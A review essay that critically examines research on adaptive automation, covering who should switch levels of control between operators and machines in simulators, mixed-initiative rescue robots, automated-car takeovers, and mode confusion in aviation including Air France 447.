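In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (1996), Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested a temporary return to manual control as a remedy for poor monitoring. Participants spent three half-hour sessions in a flight simulator, where they did a tracking task and managed fuel while an automatic system handled the engine task. They also had to notice when that system failed. One group took over the engine task for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. In another group, only those who had been monitoring badly took it over at that point. For the control group, the task stayed automatic throughout.

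Everyone detected few failures during the first 40 minutes. The two groups that then worked manually for ten minutes detected significantly more failures once the automation was running again. This result concerns how people handle failures, which most tests of adaptive automation do not examine. It also suggests that designers may not need to measure anyone's performance, since switching to manual work on a simple timetable helped too.

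However, the effect may not be reliable. In *Effects Of Display And Task Features On System Monitoring Performance*, Stader, Leavens and colleagues (2013) gave four groups a similar return to manual control halfway through and compared them with a group whose monitoring task stayed automatic. They found no significant benefit, even though Mouloua worked on both experiments. With about 60 people across the groups, they could have missed a moderate effect. People monitored better with one version of the simulation software than with the other, so the benefit of a period of manual control may depend on the display.

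How much of the time a machine should work on a task is a separate question from how much of the task it should do. Kaber and Endsley (2004) varied both in *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*. Participants did a main task along with a monitoring task. The computer helped with the main task 20, 40 or 60 percent of the time, at a low, intermediate or high level of automation, and participants did it by hand the rest of the time.

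The level of automation largely determined how well people did the main task and how aware they were of the situation. They performed best when the level was low. An intermediate level improved their awareness but did not improve their performance or reduce their workload. The share of time under automation mattered more for how demanding the main task felt and for how well people did the monitoring task. They monitored better when the computer handled the main task for longer.

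The low level produced the best performance, but not when combined with the longest periods of automation. A designer therefore can't simply take the best level from one experiment and the best schedule from another. The computer also followed a set schedule regardless of the person's state, so the experiment shows the effects of alternating between person and machine, but not whether a machine can find the right moment to switch.

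### Whether the timing helps

The 2009 experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues seems to show that it can. Sixteen people supervised a simulated drone and a ground robot on five-minute reconnaissance missions. They identified targets that the drone had found, decided whether the robot should continue or take another route whenever it stopped, and answered radio messages. They also had to press a key when an icon moved on the map.

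Participants had no help on some missions. On others, an aid that identified the drone's targets came on halfway through for everyone. In the adaptive version, the aid came on halfway through only for people who had noticed fewer than half of the map changes so far.

| Measure | No aid | Aid for everyone | Aid only after poor performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map changes noticed in the second half | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
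| Questions about the situation answered correctly in the second half | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Workload rating for the mission (out of 100) | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

Both versions of the aid helped a great deal. The adaptive version also did significantly better than the fixed one on map changes and workload, though not on the questions. (One passage in the paper puts its advantage on map changes at 54 percent, but the figures give about 35 percent.)

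But the two versions were almost identical in practice. Each person did four missions with the adaptive aid, and it stayed off in only 4 of the 64 missions. In the other 60, it came on halfway through and stayed on, exactly as in the fixed version. Even if people had noticed every map change in those four missions, this would have raised the average by less than 4 percentage points, and the actual difference was 15. Leaving out the people whose aid had stayed off did not change the conclusions. Most of the adaptive aid's advantage must therefore have come from something other than its timing, perhaps chance or what the participants expected, although Parasuraman and colleagues credit the aid with helping people when they needed it.

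They also report that the 13 people who got the aid in one set of missions caught up with the three who had done well enough not to need it. Part of this may be a statistical artefact, because the rule gave the aid to people who had just scored badly on four events. Some of them would probably have done better on the next four without help.

The brain-signal experiment by Bailey and colleagues is a better test of timing. It used the same three tasks as their experiment in which students pressed a bar to automate the joystick task, and the analysis again included 36 students. For half of them, the engagement index determined when the computer took over. Each of the other students was yoked to a partner in this group, so their switches did not depend on their own brain activity.

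If the index picks out the right moments, students whose own signals controlled the switching should have done better than their partners. They detected more faults (87 percent against 77) but had slightly larger errors in tracking and fuel management, and none of these differences was significant. Workload did not differ significantly either. With 18 students in each half, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit.

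The exception was students whose questionnaire answers suggested they would be complacent about automation. They remembered fewer instrument values than other students when the switches followed somebody else's brain signals, but not when the switches followed their own. This might mean well-timed switching helps the people most likely to stop watching. But the result comes from splitting small groups into smaller ones, so it needs repeating.

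Bailey and colleagues then compared the students whose brain signals did the switching with those who had pressed the bar. The brain-signal group rated their workload at 58.6 on average and the bar group at 73.5, the only significant difference in the manuscript. In the published version, *Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System* (2006), Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues also report better awareness of the instrument settings with brain signals.

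The partners' ratings suggest that the brain-controlled system helped students mostly by relieving them of having to choose. The partners, who got someone else's switches, rated their workload at 63.3 in the brain-signal experiment and 60.5 in the other. They had neither a choice nor switches timed to suit them, yet their workload was close to that of the students with the brain-controlled system. A simple timer might have helped students nearly as much.

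### The average effect in 35 studies

Johnson pooled 35 studies that compared automation whose level could change with either a fixed level or manual work. The results are in Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations:

*g* = (average with changing automation − average without it) / standard deviation within the groups

A further correction makes *g* slightly smaller for small samples. Johnson set the signs so that a positive value always means an improvement. For example, if people's workload ratings have a standard deviation of 15 points, a *g* of 0.50 means changing the level lowers the average rating by 7.5 points.

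The last column of the table expresses *g* as the share of the comparison group that the average person with changing automation would beat, assuming scores follow a normal curve.

| Outcome | *g* | 95% confidence interval | Share beaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task performance | 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 | 64% |
| Safety and handling of failures | 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 | 62% |
| Workload | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 69% |

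The share would be 50 percent if there were no effect, so these gains are useful but modest. Johnson also reports about 0.40 for trust in the automation, with a wider interval.

These numbers are rough. Johnson marks each one as approximate, and all three intervals in the table extend exactly 0.25 on either side, which would be a strange coincidence if they were precise. The paper describes statistics for how much the studies disagreed but doesn't report their values. Two of the studies it cites for the reduction in workload are missing from its reference list, so readers would struggle to check them.

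It is also unclear what baseline the averages use. Some studies compared adaptive automation with manual work, and almost any good automation will reduce workload relative to that. In the experiment with the drone and robot, the adaptive aid lowered workload by about 19 points compared with no aid, but the fixed aid lowered it by 10. An average that combines comparisons with manual work and with fixed automation therefore mixes the benefit of having automation with the benefit of changing its level.

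More importantly, Johnson counted a system as adaptive whether the machine or the user changed the level, so Bailey's students who pressed the bar and those whose brain signals triggered the switch would both count as using adaptive systems. Yet the difference between their workload ratings is a *g* of about 0.99, twice the average effect in the meta-analysis. The pooled results may support changing the level during a task, but they cannot show whether the person or the machine should change it.

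The safety result has a similar problem, because it averages measures of detecting critical events, recovering from failures and situation awareness. Better awareness could raise the average without anyone handling a failure better. Only two studies tested people's manual skill after they had used the automation. One found no difference between adaptive and fixed automation, and the other suggested a slight decline after adaptive automation.

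Johnson concludes that triggers based on the person's state produced the largest gains, while those based on performance produced the smallest and least consistent ones, but gives no effect size for either. Performance triggers also put the most strain on people in the plant simulation by Sauer, Kao and Wastell. Johnson suggests that people may worry about the machine taking over whenever they perform poorly. Bailey's experiment makes the advantage of bodily signals harder to accept, because switching based on a student's own brain signals worked no better than switching based on a partner's.

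The assembly experiment in *Maybe adaptive (not adaptable) automation in production* tested the two arrangements separately, but neither was consistently better. Six people worked with a robot that adjusted its own speed, 11 set the robot's speed with buttons, and 10 worked with a robot at constant speed. The self-adjusting robot took 320 seconds on average for its part of each gearbox, compared with 381 with buttons and 446 at constant speed. Its users also felt most absorbed in the work, but they differed significantly only from the constant-speed group. Satisfaction with the collaboration did not differ significantly between the groups.

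Berretta and colleagues call the comparison of times somewhat "unfair", because they had fixed the constant speed at 65 percent of the maximum and the other two robots could go faster. Because the robot did the same share of the work in all three groups, the experiment is about who should set a robot's pace, and the results may not apply to changes in the level of automation.

### When the machine decides who acts

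Johnson's analysis covers five kinds of outcome (performance, safety, workload, trust and skill) but not human control. A system could improve all five while leaving people with less say over their work.

Whether adaptive automation reduces the number of decisions people make depends on what it replaces. If operators could previously change the level themselves, they lose the decision about when to work by hand. If the task was previously always automatic, they may gain decisions. In the 1996 experiment, a temporary return to manual control gave people ten minutes of work with the engine that the control group never had, though they did not choose when to do it.

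The lost choice also matters more when the person could have used it. A nurse too busy to look at the pump loses little when it takes over dosing without a request. The loss is more serious for someone who wants to keep the task and can do it. Johnson gives the example of an operator who has made a small error and could recover from it, but whose machine takes over at once. A performance trigger can cause such takeovers repeatedly, which takes practice away from the people who may need it most.

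People may still feel in control of a machine that adjusts itself if they understand the rule it follows. In the assembly experiment, the self-adjusting robot moved at full speed when the person's head and hands were at least 75 centimetres away, slowed steadily as they came closer and stopped at 25 centimetres. Its users rated their autonomy at 2.2 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.5 for people with buttons and 1.2 for those whose robot moved at a constant speed. Berretta and colleagues suggest that people who understood the rule could control the robot indirectly by moving nearer or farther away. This explanation is plausible, but only six people used the self-adjusting robot, so the similarity to the button group could easily be due to chance. People could not control a robot this way if it responded to an EEG index they could neither see nor deliberately change.

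Another way to preserve agency is to let the machine choose when to change the level but ask the person's permission first. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, tested 24 Army aviators on simulated flight tasks. Software estimated each pilot's workload to guide when automation should take over a task. The handoff was voluntary in some sessions and forced in others. Pilots understood the situation better and trusted the automation more when the handoff was voluntary. This is good evidence that asking for consent can help people follow what is happening, as well as protect their say in it.

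In the same experiment, displays that showed the automation's state and the reasons for its actions increased workload, and pilots understood the situation better without them. This complicates the usual advice to explain every switch. Vogl and colleagues recommend voluntary handoffs with simple displays, and explanations at selected times or on request. Johnson, by contrast, wants adaptive systems to show the current level of automation and preferably the reason for each change.

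When the machine must ask permission to change the level, the decision to switch is at level 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale. People keep that decision but also some of the burden of choosing. Answering a proposal is probably easier than noticing that one needs help, but a pilot who is too busy to answer gets no help. At level 6, the machine makes the switch unless the person vetoes it in time. That pilot would then get help, but another could lose a task to the machine by missing the message.

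## Experiments in which operator and robot can both switch

In mixed-initiative control, either the operator or the robot can change the level of automation at any moment, even to reverse a change the other has just made. The robot can switch without the operator's approval and without first allowing time for a veto.

The most direct test of letting both operator and robot switch the level of automation comes from a robotics group at the University of Birmingham. *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin, 2019) studied robots of the kind that rescuers send into collapsed buildings. Operators still steer most of these robots by hand. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, plant workers with only brief training drove robots for hours while wearing protective suits. The robots had some autonomous abilities, which the industry did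 not trust.

The Birmingham robot has two levels of automation. In joystick driving, the operator steers with the help of a camera picture and a map. In autonomous navigation, the operator clicks a place on the map, and the robot plans a route and drives there. The operator chooses the destination at both levels.

### Joystick, autonomy or a choice of the two

Before letting the robot switch levels, the group tested whether people could do so well. Chiou, Bieksaite and colleagues (2016), in *Experimental analysis of a variable autonomy framework*, had people drive a simulated robot to the far end of a maze and back. In one part of the maze, noise in the robot's laser scanner made autonomous navigation worse. In another, the operator had to look at ten cards, each showing two three-dimensional objects, and say whether the objects were identical or mirror images. The robot passed through both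 parts in each direction.

The 23 people with usable data took 413.6 seconds on average when they could switch levels with a button, 3.7 percent less than with the joystick alone (429.6 seconds) and 14.5 percent less than with autonomous navigation alone (483.9 seconds). Both differences were significant. People had about 0.6 collisions per run when they could switch or had only autonomy, compared with 2.4 with only the joystick. Workload with switching (41.4) was lower than with the joystick (47.8) but higher than with autonomy (35.2).

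The maze favoured switching because each level of automation worked poorly in one place where the other still worked well. On a course without the noise and the cards, switching might have helped little.

### What makes the robot switch

A robot that shares the switch needs a sign that the current level is working badly. Chiou and colleagues used an "expert", which here means route-planning software that works from a map free of sensor noise and unexpected obstacles. The expert continually calculates how fast the robot should be moving towards its destination, and the controller compares this with the robot's actual speed:

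error = expert's speed − actual speed

A short delay is no reason to switch, so the controller keeps a running average that gives most weight to the past:

new average = 0.06 × latest error + 0.94 × previous average

The robot's limited acceleration caps the error at 0.1 metres per second. If a robot that has been keeping up with the expert suddenly stops, the average after 20 readings is 0.1 × (1 − 0.94²⁰), or about 0.071. That is just above 0.07, the threshold at which the first version of the controller switched levels. The researchers chose the weight and the threshold by replaying runs from 2016 and looking for the values that best reproduced when operators switched, so any bad habits those operators had could have carried over to the robot.

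In a pilot test, this version switched far too often. The final version uses fuzzy logic, which allows an error to be partly "medium" and partly "large". It switches only if the error is large and the robot is not reversing. By the paper's definitions, "large" outweighs "medium" above about 0.074 metres per second, which is barely higher than the old threshold. The exception for reversing was probably the more important change, because someone backing out of a corner makes no progress towards the destination but needs to finish the manoeuvre.

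This is a performance trigger, but it measures the combined progress of operator and robot. When there is a delay, it gives control to the other side, whether the operator is distracted or the robot is stuck. The design assumes that the other side can do better and that the operator is willing to hand over control or take it back. Operators learned of each switch from a spoken message, an on-screen notice and an aircraft engine-failure alarm.

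### The simulated maze

Sixteen participants from the 2016 experiment returned to the same maze seven months later. Each did one run in which only the robot could switch levels and one in which both the robot and the person could. For the condition in which only the person could switch, Chiou and colleagues used the same participants' results from 2016.

| Average per run | Only the person switches | Only the robot switches | Both can switch |
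|---|---|---|---|
| Completion time | 418.5 s | 392.3 s | 374.2 s |
| Collisions | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| Time for a set of cards | 40.0 s | 33.2 s | 34.5 s |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 43.6 | 28.9 | 33.2 |
| Switches | 10.4 | 3.1 | 13.6 |

The task took 6.3 percent less time with robot switching than with switching by the person alone, and 10.6 percent less with shared switching. Shared switching was 4.6 percent faster than robot switching. All three time differences were significant (p < 0.01), but the differences in collisions were not. Workload was significantly higher when only the person could switch than in either of the other arrangements. The workload difference between those two was borderline significant (p = 0.05).

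The largest of these savings is the hardest to trust because of the seven-month gap. People had already driven through this maze several times before they tried the two new arrangements, so practice may have made them faster. Practice may also have affected the results for the cards and the workload ratings.

The comparison between robot switching and shared switching is fairer, because every participant did both in the same experiment and the researchers varied the order. Letting the person switch too saved 18 seconds and raised workload by about 4 points. This is evidence for letting a person share the switching with a robot, whereas the 10.6 percent saving was supposed to show the value of adding a robot when a person already switches. *Experimental Evaluation of Model Predictive Mixed-Initiative Variable Autonomy Systems* (Ramesh, Braun and colleagues, 2023) cites an experiment by Li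 and others on remotely operated space equipment, whose results also favoured shared switching over switching by the machine alone.

Even the fairer comparison's result has more than one possible explanation. People had practised choosing when to switch in 2016, which could help them only when they could switch levels themselves. *Mixed-initiative Variable Autonomy for Remotely Operated Mobile Robots* (Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin, 2021), the journal version of the paper, suggests two others. The person and robot together may have made better switches than the robot alone, or having some say over the level may have kept people more engaged.

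Chiou and colleagues also compared each pair of arrangements without using a stricter threshold to account for the number of comparisons. But they first tested whether the three arrangements differed at all, which keeps the risk of a false positive at roughly 5 percent for each measure. The differences in completion time would also remain significant under the usual correction for three comparisons, which lowers the threshold from 0.05 to about 0.017, though the borderline difference in workload would not. However, the researchers tested eight measures. If none of them really differed and the tests were independent, there would be a 34 percent chance of at least one significant result.

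When both could switch, the robot made only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches in an average run, and it made none for 4 of the 16 people. The operators switched roughly once every half minute, about as often as when only they could switch, unlike the plant operators who seldom changed levels. Much of the switching evidently reflected personal style, since people who switched a lot in 2016 also switched a lot seven months later (a correlation of 0.85), and those who switched more did not perform better.

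The robot's ability to switch levels may have helped even when the robot didn't use it. Most participants trusted the robot to take over if they stopped driving, and one said they could "completely neglect the robot" and it would still do something useful. That trust leaves more attention for the cards, but it would be riskier if the robot's sensors failed in a way that the controller couldn't detect.

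### How much practice explains

The group later measured the effect of practice directly in *Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems* (Chiou, Talha and Stolkin, 2023), a study they first presented in 2019. They gave 20 people about 20 minutes of training and then five identical runs through a larger simulated arena. Half the participants used a system in which only they could switch levels, while the other half used one in which the robot could switch too.

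| Average completion time | First run | Fifth run | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the person switches | 290.8 s | 280.1 s | 3.7% |
| Both can switch | 291.5 s | 281.6 s | 3.4% |

Both groups improved significantly, and neither was faster. On their fifth run, people were still slower than an experienced experimenter, who took 272 or 273 seconds, so they were probably still learning. Chiou and colleagues conclude that practice partly explains the advantage of shared switching in the earlier maze. If practice helped about as much there as it did here, it would account for roughly a third of the 10.6 percent advantage.

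Each group had only ten people, but their times on the fifth run were similar enough to exclude a large effect. The spread of the results implies a 95 percent confidence interval from about 4 seconds faster with shared switching to about 7 seconds slower. A saving of 10.6 percent would have been 30 seconds, but no arrangement could have saved that much on this course, since even the experimenter was only about 8 seconds faster than the participants. Participants also let the robot drive more than three-quarters of the time, so the controller had few chances to help a distracted driver.

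The experimenter drove by hand for about 40 percent of each run, more than the participants did. In the earlier maze, too, runs with more autonomous navigation tended to have worse scores when both operator and robot could switch (a correlation of 0.63). Fast runs seem to have depended partly on knowing when to drive by hand.

People in the group with shared switching answered 6.6 questions about rotated objects correctly before they started driving and 8.5 in the fifth run. The other group started at 9.0 and finished at 9.4, which was not a significant improvement. The researchers think people with shared switching had learned to rely on the robot for help. Their improvement appears to favour shared switching, but it only brought them closer to the score that the other group had from the beginning.

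### A real robot in a real building

The second experiment in Chiou and colleagues' 2019 paper removed the seven-month gap. Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part before, drove a real robot around one floor of a university building. They searched for victims, represented by a toy meerkat (alive) and a teddy bear (dead), and for signs warning of hazards such as radiation. After leaving each search area, they marked what they had found on a paper floor plan.

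The robot had more realistic problems in this experiment. A box that was not on its map narrowed the entrance to an office, shiny surfaces confused its laser scanner, and the wireless connection was weak in one room. Each participant tried three arrangements, in varying order.

| Average per run | Joystick only | Only the person switches | Both can switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion time | 366.3 s | 327.9 s | 349.5 s |
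| Collisions | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 38.9 | 25.9 | 29.9 |
| Switches | None | 9.1 | 15.1 |

People were now fastest when only they could switch, finishing 10.5 percent sooner than with the joystick alone, a significant difference. When the robot could switch too, they finished 4.6 percent sooner than with the joystick but took 6.6 percent longer than when only they could switch. Neither difference was significant, so the experiment doesn't establish that sharing the switch slowed people down. However, the advantage from the maze did not reappear in this fairer test. Workload was about the same whether or not the robot could switch too, and was lower than with the joystick, though only marginally so when both could switch.

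The experiment did not test autonomous navigation alone or switching by the robot alone, so it can't show whether letting the operator switch as well as the robot would have saved time here, as it did in the maze.

### Conflict for control

The researchers blame the disappointing result on what they call conflict for control, in which operator and robot repeatedly override each other. Participants were supposed to stop in the middle of each office, where they could see both the victim and the sign, but some drove closer to read the sign or see it better. The controller's destination was still the middle of the room, so it registered a lack of progress and switched to autonomous navigation. The operator, who had not finished looking, switched back. Something similar happened when participants struggled to squeeze past the box.

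After each switch, the controller had to wait a couple of seconds before switching again. This wait was too short to help, because an operator may need much longer to inspect something. The rule about reversing prevented one kind of mistake but not this one, because an operator driving up to a sign is moving forwards.

The paper doesn't report how many conflicts occurred, but the number of switches fits this account. When both could switch, the robot switched 3.4 times per run and the operator about 11.7 times, compared with 9.1 when only the operator could switch. The operator's extra 2.6 switches could be reversals of most of the robot's switches. Participants said they generally trusted the controller but felt restricted and sometimes found it intrusive. Others thought it redundant because they could easily press the button themselves.

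Runs with more robot-initiated switches were also slower (a correlation of 0.68). Conflict over control could explain this, because an operator who has to take control back loses time and attention. But the controller switches when progress is slow, so people driving slowly for any other reason would also have triggered it more often. A longer run also leaves more time for switches. Chiou and colleagues accept that the controller may have been more active for people who needed more help. The correlation is also imprecise because only 12 people took part (the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.18 to 0.90).

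An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by cancelling half of the controller's switches at random. If conflict causes the delay, operators should lose less time after a cancelled switch than after one that goes ahead. If the switches merely happen when operators are struggling, operators should lose at least as much time after a cancelled switch.

### Making the robot interrupt less

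Two later experiments gave the controller more information in an attempt to reduce conflict. Chiou and Stolkin worked on both, so neither is an independent replication.

Panagopoulos, Petousakis and colleagues (2022), in *A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics*, added a webcam and software that estimates from the operator's head position whether they are looking at the controls. Other software uses the robot's path and direction to infer where the operator is trying to go. The new controller lets the operator keep driving by joystick if they are looking at the screen and appear to be exploring. If they look away while the robot is moving under joystick control, the controller switches to autonomous navigation.

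Thirteen people tried the old and new controllers in a simulated disaster site.

| Average per run | Old controller | New controller |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts noted by experimenters | 9.9 | 4.8 |
| Conflicts reported by operators | 9.0 | 3.9 |
| Switches by the robot | 11.6 | 5.5 |
| All switches | 28.2 | 16.4 |
| Collisions | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Completion time | 283 s | 272 s |

With the old controller, the level changed about once every ten seconds. The new one significantly reduced conflicts, switches and collisions, but not completion time or workload. (The paper gives p = 0.23 for collisions, but its test statistic implies 0.023.) Panagopoulos and colleagues attribute the drop in collisions to the drop in conflicts. This is plausible, since operators were often trying to steer through narrow spaces when the robot took over.

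The new controller seems to have reduced conflict mainly by intervening less, evidently helped by having more information about the operator. When it did intervene, operators objected nearly as often as before. The experimenters counted about 0.85 conflicts per robot switch with the old controller and 0.86 with the new one, while the operators' own counts suggest a small improvement, from 0.77 to 0.69.

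Ramesh and colleagues tried to make the robot switch before a problem occurred. Their controller divides the route into sections and uses earlier simulations to choose the level that should keep the robot working better in each one. Fourteen people compared it with the original controller. With the new controller, experimenters counted 2.2 conflicts per run instead of 6.4, and participants reported 1.7 instead of 3.9. Completion time did not differ significantly (178 seconds versus 171).

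The researchers had programmed the locations of rough ground and sensor noise into the robot. A robot that had to detect these hazards itself would make more mistakes and probably cause more conflicts. With the predictive controller, people also drove by hand for 45 percent of the run instead of 36 percent, and took about 2.5 seconds longer to answer each question in a second task.

Nine of the 14 participants preferred the predictive controller and only one preferred the original. That person thought the original made "silly mistakes" that were easy to spot, while the predictive one might make smarter mistakes that were harder to detect. This closely resembles Bainbridge's advice that automation should fail obviously.

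The two experiments show that letting both operator and robot switch can cause less conflict than it did in 2019. Neither included runs in which only the operator could switch, so they don't show whether sharing the switching is any better than leaving it to the operator. Adding this third arrangement would have required only one more run per person.

### What the operators controlled

These experiments show more about efficiency than about human agency. They count switches, which are one kind of decision, and operators made most of them whenever they were able to switch. But the counts don't distinguish switches that an operator wanted to make from those that only reversed the robot's last switch. An operator in constant conflict with the robot would therefore seem to make more decisions than one whose robot didn't intervene.

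None of the papers reports a rating of how much in control people felt while driving. *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems* (Chiou, McCabe and colleagues, 2021) has the nearest evidence, from questionnaires in the training experiment. After each run, participants rated their trust in the robot, their confidence in themselves, and how well they and the robot had understood each other's intentions. Average ratings did not differ significantly between participants who shared the ability to switch with the robot and those who alone could switch. These ratings don't measure how much in control participants felt, since someone can trust a robot completely, or be confident of finishing a task, without feeling in control.

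The questionnaires also measured locus of control, a personality trait that describes how much people think their own actions determine what happens in their lives. Participants answered these questions once, before they drove, so the answers cannot show how either arrangement made them feel. In the 2016 experiment, many participants said they strongly preferred being able to switch levels to using either level alone, because it was "more fun", although it was also more stressful than autonomous navigation. Chiou and colleagues suggest that this may reflect a stronger sense of agency, but they did not test it.

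Completion times for whole runs are also weak evidence of how well people could take over when autonomous navigation performed poorly. Participants in the training experiment knew that the laser scanner would become noisy at some point and had practised dealing with it. An operator who did not expect the fault might have taken much longer to notice it and pick up the joystick.

When both sides can switch, operators can take control back but can't be sure of keeping it. They could always recover the joystick by pressing a button, but if progress remained slow, the controller could take it away again a few seconds later. Ramesh and colleagues told participants that neither the operator nor the robot had ultimate authority. When only the person can switch, an operator who takes the joystick can keep it for as long as they like. A shared system could also allow this by locking the level whenever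 an operator reverses the robot's switch, but it then couldn't help if the operator became distracted before releasing the lock.

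## What a switch costs: mode confusion and late takeover

The Birmingham operators lost time when their robot took over at a bad moment. But a switch can do harm even when the new level of automation is right, because people need time to adjust to it and may not realise that the level has changed.

### The steps of a takeover

Most research on takeovers concerns cars. In conditionally automated driving, the car drives itself in certain conditions, such as on a motorway with clear lane markings, and the driver may do something else. When the car approaches the limit of what it can handle, it signals the driver to take over. The time between the signal and that limit is called the time budget.

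Suppose a driver is reading on her phone when the lane markings are about to end. She first has to notice the request to take over, which is harder if it is only a light on the dashboard. She looks up, puts the phone down and moves her hands to the wheel. She then has to work out where the other cars are, how fast they are moving and what the problem is before she can choose whether to steer or brake. Even after she acts, she may wander in the lane until she regains the feel of the car.

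Drivers can act before they have finished the earlier steps. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, note that the time drivers need to prepare to steer or brake varies little between situations, perhaps because it is largely a reflex. They therefore measure takeover time up to the first deliberate input, usually a turn of the wheel by more than 2 degrees or a press of the brake pedal by more than 10 percent. This criterion is still easy to meet, since even a driver who swerves the wrong way counts as having taken over.

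### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all in simulators. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. At 70 miles an hour, a car travels 85 metres in 2.72 seconds.

In comparisons within the same experiment, drivers took 1.33 seconds longer on average to take over when they were holding a device, and 1.19 seconds longer when they had their eyes closed beforehand. Surrounding traffic added 0.49 seconds, and a visual task that left the hands free added 0.29. Age had no consistent effect. Some of these estimates are rough. The figures for closed eyes and traffic come from five or fewer studies each, and the estimate for a handheld device was only about 0.56 seconds in a statistical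 model that adjusted for other differences between experiments.

In the same model, the level of automation appears to matter. Under otherwise similar conditions, drivers who had to keep watching the road took about 1.62 seconds, compared with 2.15 for those who did not.

Drivers took an average of 1.35 seconds longer to take over when they had a larger time budget, and they may use the extra time to check their mirrors or adjust their seat. Zhang and colleagues therefore doubt that designers should aim for the shortest possible takeover.

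Average takeover times also don't show how long the slowest drivers take. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues list, young drivers talking on the phone in heavy traffic had 7 seconds to take over and took 3.66 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.24. If their times followed a log-normal curve, which has a long tail of slow responses, about one driver in 60 would need more than 7 seconds. Published averages also leave out drivers who never responded.

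For real cars, Liang and colleagues calculate a different figure, an average of only 1.14 seconds to take over, based on 1,143 cases reported by four manufacturers. But the drivers were probably test drivers watching for trouble. If so, their times are little help in predicting how quickly someone reading a phone would take over.

Drivers take much longer when nothing is urgent. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton had 26 people either monitor the car or read a newspaper until the car prompted them to resume control. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, according to The Engineer's *UK team flags importance of transition time for driverless cars*. At 70 miles an hour, the slowest driver would have travelled about 800 metres in that time.

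### Driving well again

Drivers who take over from automation can start steering long before they can steer steadily. Venturer's *Literature Review of Handover Issues*, from a British project on driverless cars, describes a simulator study by Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), *Transition to manual*, in which drivers at 70 miles an hour needed 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering. At that speed, a car travels 1.1 to 1.25 kilometres in that time. Slightly unsteady steering matters little on an empty road, but it matters more if the driver has to avoid something straight away.

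Venturer also describes an earlier experiment by Merat and Jamson in which drivers responded immediately to the handover signal but braked less effectively than in manual driving, because they were less aware of the situation. A very quick response can even be a bad sign. Zhang and colleagues cite several studies in which drivers with little time to take over reacted fast but braked or steered too hard.

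### Losing track of the mode

A driver who gets a takeover request knows that the level is changing, but an aircraft's automation can change modes without any command from the pilot at that moment, for example when the aircraft reaches a target altitude. The pilot may then have mode confusion, a mistaken belief about which mode the automation is in or what that mode will do.

In *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, Sarter and Woods (1993) studied 20 airline pilots on a simulated Boeing 737 flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had flown highly automated aircraft for about 1,000 hours on average, and the other six were finishing their training on the 737. Before takeoff, the experimenters asked each pilot how to abort the takeoff at 40 knots. Sixteen said they would pull back the throttles, reverse the thrust and brake. But below 64 knots, the automatic throttle would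 push the levers forward again unless the pilot disconnected it. Only four said they would disconnect it, and one of them did not know why this was necessary.

These pilots were describing what they would do. In a real takeoff, they might have felt the levers move and held them back, but Sarter and Woods doubt this because pilots who don't expect the levers to move are unlikely to be ready.

Later in the flight, pilots had to explain how they would leave the automatic approach mode if a controller told them to turn away from other traffic. Three knew all three methods, and seven knew none. Another seven named a method that works but also one that doesn't, which could delay them in an emergency. The experimenters also cut off the signal that guides an aircraft's descent to the runway. The related indications vanished from a display the pilots were looking at, yet some took several minutes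 to notice.

Sarter and Woods blame gaps in pilots' knowledge as well as displays that show too little of what the automation is doing. Experienced pilots made some errors less often. Two of the 14 entered a new target at least once without activating a mode to reach it, compared with five of the six trainees.

Such confusion contributed to a crash at Bangalore in 1990. The pilot had unknowingly put the aircraft into a mode called open descent, in which the engines idle and the automation ignores altitude limits the crew entered earlier. One way to activate this mode was to select a lower altitude when the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target. The pilot did this, probably without realising it was that close. The crew discovered the mode 10 seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines idling.

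Pilots can guard against mode confusion by checking the mode, but they don't always do so. The Flight Safety Foundation (2010) published a survey of 276 pilots at a US airline. Of these, 62 percent said they deliberately checked, after at least 86 percent of route changes, that the navigation mode was engaged. After an interruption, such as a problem in the cabin, only 20 percent said they checked the automation's mode that often, and 38 percent said they checked it less than half the time.

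### Air France 447

The crew of Air France flight 447 had to take over suddenly and were confused about the automation. The plane, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. The BEA, France's air accident investigator, published its final report on the crash in 2012.

At about 2:02 a.m., the captain left the cockpit to rest, and two copilots remained. At 2:10:05, the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust control. Ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, so the computers were receiving inconsistent speeds. The copilot who was flying said "I have the controls" almost at once, so the takeover was excellent in speed, though not in other respects.

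The inconsistent speeds also changed the flight control law, the rules by which computers turn movements of the pilot's stick into movements of the aircraft. Under normal law, the computers prevent a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. The A330 switched to a form of alternate law without this protection. The stick now controlled roll directly but still controlled the nose in much the same way.

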